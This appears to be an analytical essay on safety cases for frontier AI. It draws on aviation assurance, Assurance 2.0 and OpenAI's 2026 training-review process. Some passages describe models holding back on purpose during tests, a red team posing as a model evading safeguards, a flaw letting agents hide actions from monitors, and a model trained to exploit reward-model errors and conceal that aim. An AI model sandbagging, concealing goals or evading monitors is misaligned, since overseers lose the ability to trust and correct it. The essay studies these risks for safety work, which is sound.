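A safety case works only if the people who prepare it and the people who review it both look for hazards. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air pipe and that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was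 safe anyway, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly but indicated that it was satisfied.

### A small case for one model

Suppose a developer wants to argue that a new model cannot give serious help to someone who wants to take over a small company's network. The developer first makes the claim exact. The attacker has ordinary computer skills, and "serious help" means that the attacker succeeds with the model's help at least one time in 20. The case could then consist of five sub-claims:

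| Sub-claim | What supports it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| People with ordinary skills, using the model, take over a simulated network less than 5% of the time | Tests: 59 attempts without a success, which gives 95% confidence | A fault in the simulation that made success impossible |
| A real small company's network is no easier to attack | Judgement, after comparison with real networks | A common weakness missing from the simulation, such as staff who give out passwords by phone |
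| The testers got as much out of the model as attackers will | Partly tests, with better tools and a copy that refuses less; partly assumption | A new way of prompting that raises the success rate |
| The model did not hold back | Mostly assumption | Signs that it recognised the test and failed on purpose |
| Attackers will have only the version tested | Assumption about updates and the developer's security | Stolen weights, or an update that adds abilities |

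Only the first sub-claim rests wholly on tests. If each of the five has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. Bringing that down to 5% would mean reducing the doubt about each to 1%. This is easy for the first sub-claim, because 90 clean attempts give 99% confidence, but further attempts don't reduce the doubt about the other four.

Leading developers can no longer use this argument for this attack, because models such as Claude Mythos Preview have completed it in AISI's simulated network. They must instead argue that safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and limits on accounts will stop attackers, and that argument needs different sub-claims and tests.

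### The proposals of 2024

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. In the future, a developer might also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk.

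In November researchers at AISI and GovAI published a template for the first kind of argument, applied to cyber-attacks. The developer describes who might attack what and how, then tests the model on tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of each attack. The small case above follows the same order. A second template, *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025), covers controls. Its evidence comes from a red team that acts as a model trying to get past the developer's safeguards.

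Developers have published pieces of such arguments. In 2025 OpenAI added Safeguards Reports to its release process, according to its *updating our preparedness framework*. These reports describe how the company designs its safeguards and checks that they work. Anthropic came closer to a full case in October 2025 with a pilot report in which it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with the conclusion but not with every step of the argument.

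### What evaluation leaves out

The most thorough comparison with older industries comes from Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Robin Bloomfield was among the first to propose structured safety cases, and John Rushby is the critic of EVA, the expert-system checker. They describe how engineers develop a critical system such as an autopilot in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including weather, sensors and people.
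2. State what the system must do in that environment.
3. Look for hazards, meaning circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Build the overall safety case.

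According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure in step 7, even though engineers rely mainly on code reviews, analysis and testing. They attribute the accidents to step 5, which in Boehm's terms makes them failures of validation rather than verification. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the possibility that a single faulty sensor would mislead the flight software.

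Trained models make steps 6 and 7 difficult because engineers do not know in detail how a model works. General-purpose models also make steps 1 to 5 difficult because nobody knows where people will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through a range of representative applications, not only the worst imaginable ones, because a minor harm can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale. They credit "guaranteed safe AI" with taking the engineering approach seriously, but say it covers only steps 1, 4 and 7.

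Bloomfield and Rushby found none of this in the company and national frameworks they examined, apart from that proposal. The frameworks relied on red-teaming and similar tests, which they thought gave very low confidence. The frameworks also dealt with faults by adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They wanted developers to surround the model with *guards*, strongly assured monitors like those on the taxiing aircraft.

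Part of this criticism has gone out of date since Bloomfield and Rushby first presented it at an AISI conference in November 2024. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that monitors OpenAI's models. Classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

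These monitors are less dependable than the guards Bloomfield and Rushby had in mind, because many of them are trained models too. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

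### Writing the doubts down

Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at MIT, objected in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. This is *confirmation bias*, and the Nimrod safety case is a clear example. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main hazards, and designed their method, *Assurance 2.0*, to counter them.

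The method allows only five kinds of step in an argument, all of which could appear in the small case:

- *Concretion* makes a vague claim exact, as when "serious help" becomes success one time in 20.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, as when a simulated network stands in for real ones.
- *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, such as one for each way into the network.
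- *Calculation* derives one value from others, as 59 failures give a limit of 5%.
- *Evidence incorporation* attaches the record of what the testers did.

Each step should be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. For example, an argument that is divided by ways of attack needs a *side-claim* that the list of ways is complete. The people making the case should also be unable to think of any new information that would change their judgement. The small case does not meet this second requirement, because the developer knows that a new prompting method could change the result.

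Assurance 2.0 records such doubts as *defeaters*, which anyone can attach to any part of the argument. The authors must refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so that later reviewers can see how the authors answered them. Reviewers can also write a *counter-case*, an argument that the system is unsafe.

Authors must be equally sceptical of evidence, asking how much a result adds to what they already believed and whether it would also fit the opposite claim. Suppose a reviewer of the small case initially thinks the model is equally likely to be capable or incapable of the attack. An incapable model would fail all 59 attempts. The reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a capable model would also fail them all, because the testers handled it badly or because it held back. After 59 failures, the reviewer should be 1/(1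 + 0.2), or 83%, confident that the model is incapable. Another thousand failures would add almost nothing if a badly handled model kept failing for the same reason.

Critics of numerical confidence have a point here, because the 20% is a guess. If the reviewer had guessed 50%, the answer would be 67%. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They showed that the methods could give implausible results and found little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby reply to this kind of worry by combining doubts conservatively, much as the 25% above was reached by adding them. That prevents overconfidence in the sum, but the numbers being added are still judgements. The more useful reply seems to be that a written guess gives an independent challenger something specific to attack,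 provided they have the time and access to do so.

### Looking inside the model

Evidence from a model's internals could reduce that 20%. Suppose inspectors detected poor testing or deliberate failure in three out of four cases and raised no false alarms. The chance of a capable model slipping through would fall from 20% to 5%, and if the inspectors found nothing, the reviewer's confidence would rise from 83% to 95%.

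Nobody knows whether inspectors can detect that much, but one experiment at Anthropic tested the general idea. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the secret aim of exploiting errors in *reward models*, the models that score replies during training. They trained it on invented documents about these errors, then taught it to exploit some of them, and also trained it not to admit the aim. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong.

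Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all found the hidden aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. Some investigators used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's internal state.

The result supports giving auditors more than chat access to a model. It does not show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data, where documents about reward models gave a strong clue. If a model acquired an aim by accident, its training data might contain no such documents. The calculation above would need a detection rate, and four teams and one planted fault are too few to estimate one.

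### OpenAI's cases and their reviewers

OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and did not expect to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power soon, because models become complex in new ways with each new level of ability.

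*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, lists OpenAI's checks. The document must cover training against misbehaviour, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, staff must start a plan to pause every run that depends on that argument.

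The dissenting report resembles a counter-case, and under the pause plan a new flaw counts as a defeater. But the challengers work for the same company, and QinetiQ's failure over the Nimrod shows that even a separate company can approve a safety case too easily.

Training resumed on 1 October. On 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI does not appear to have published a full safety case, so outsiders cannot yet judge one.

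Outside assessors will see some of the material. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, TheZvi describes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. Transluce will receive safety case documents and spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. TheZvi objects that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

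Anthropic has promised METR's staff broader, "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, though not to some secrets such as the designs of its models, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR reported that OpenAI had redacted some findings from the earlier pilot.

Apollo Research has the assignment that looks most like a safety case. Six people will spend four months testing four claims:

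1. Training did not reward the model for *subversion*, meaning covert work against its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. A clean record in tests and internal use is weak evidence if the monitors could not have detected an attempt. OpenAI found in its own measurements that Astra's written reasoning gives a monitor less information than Sol's did.
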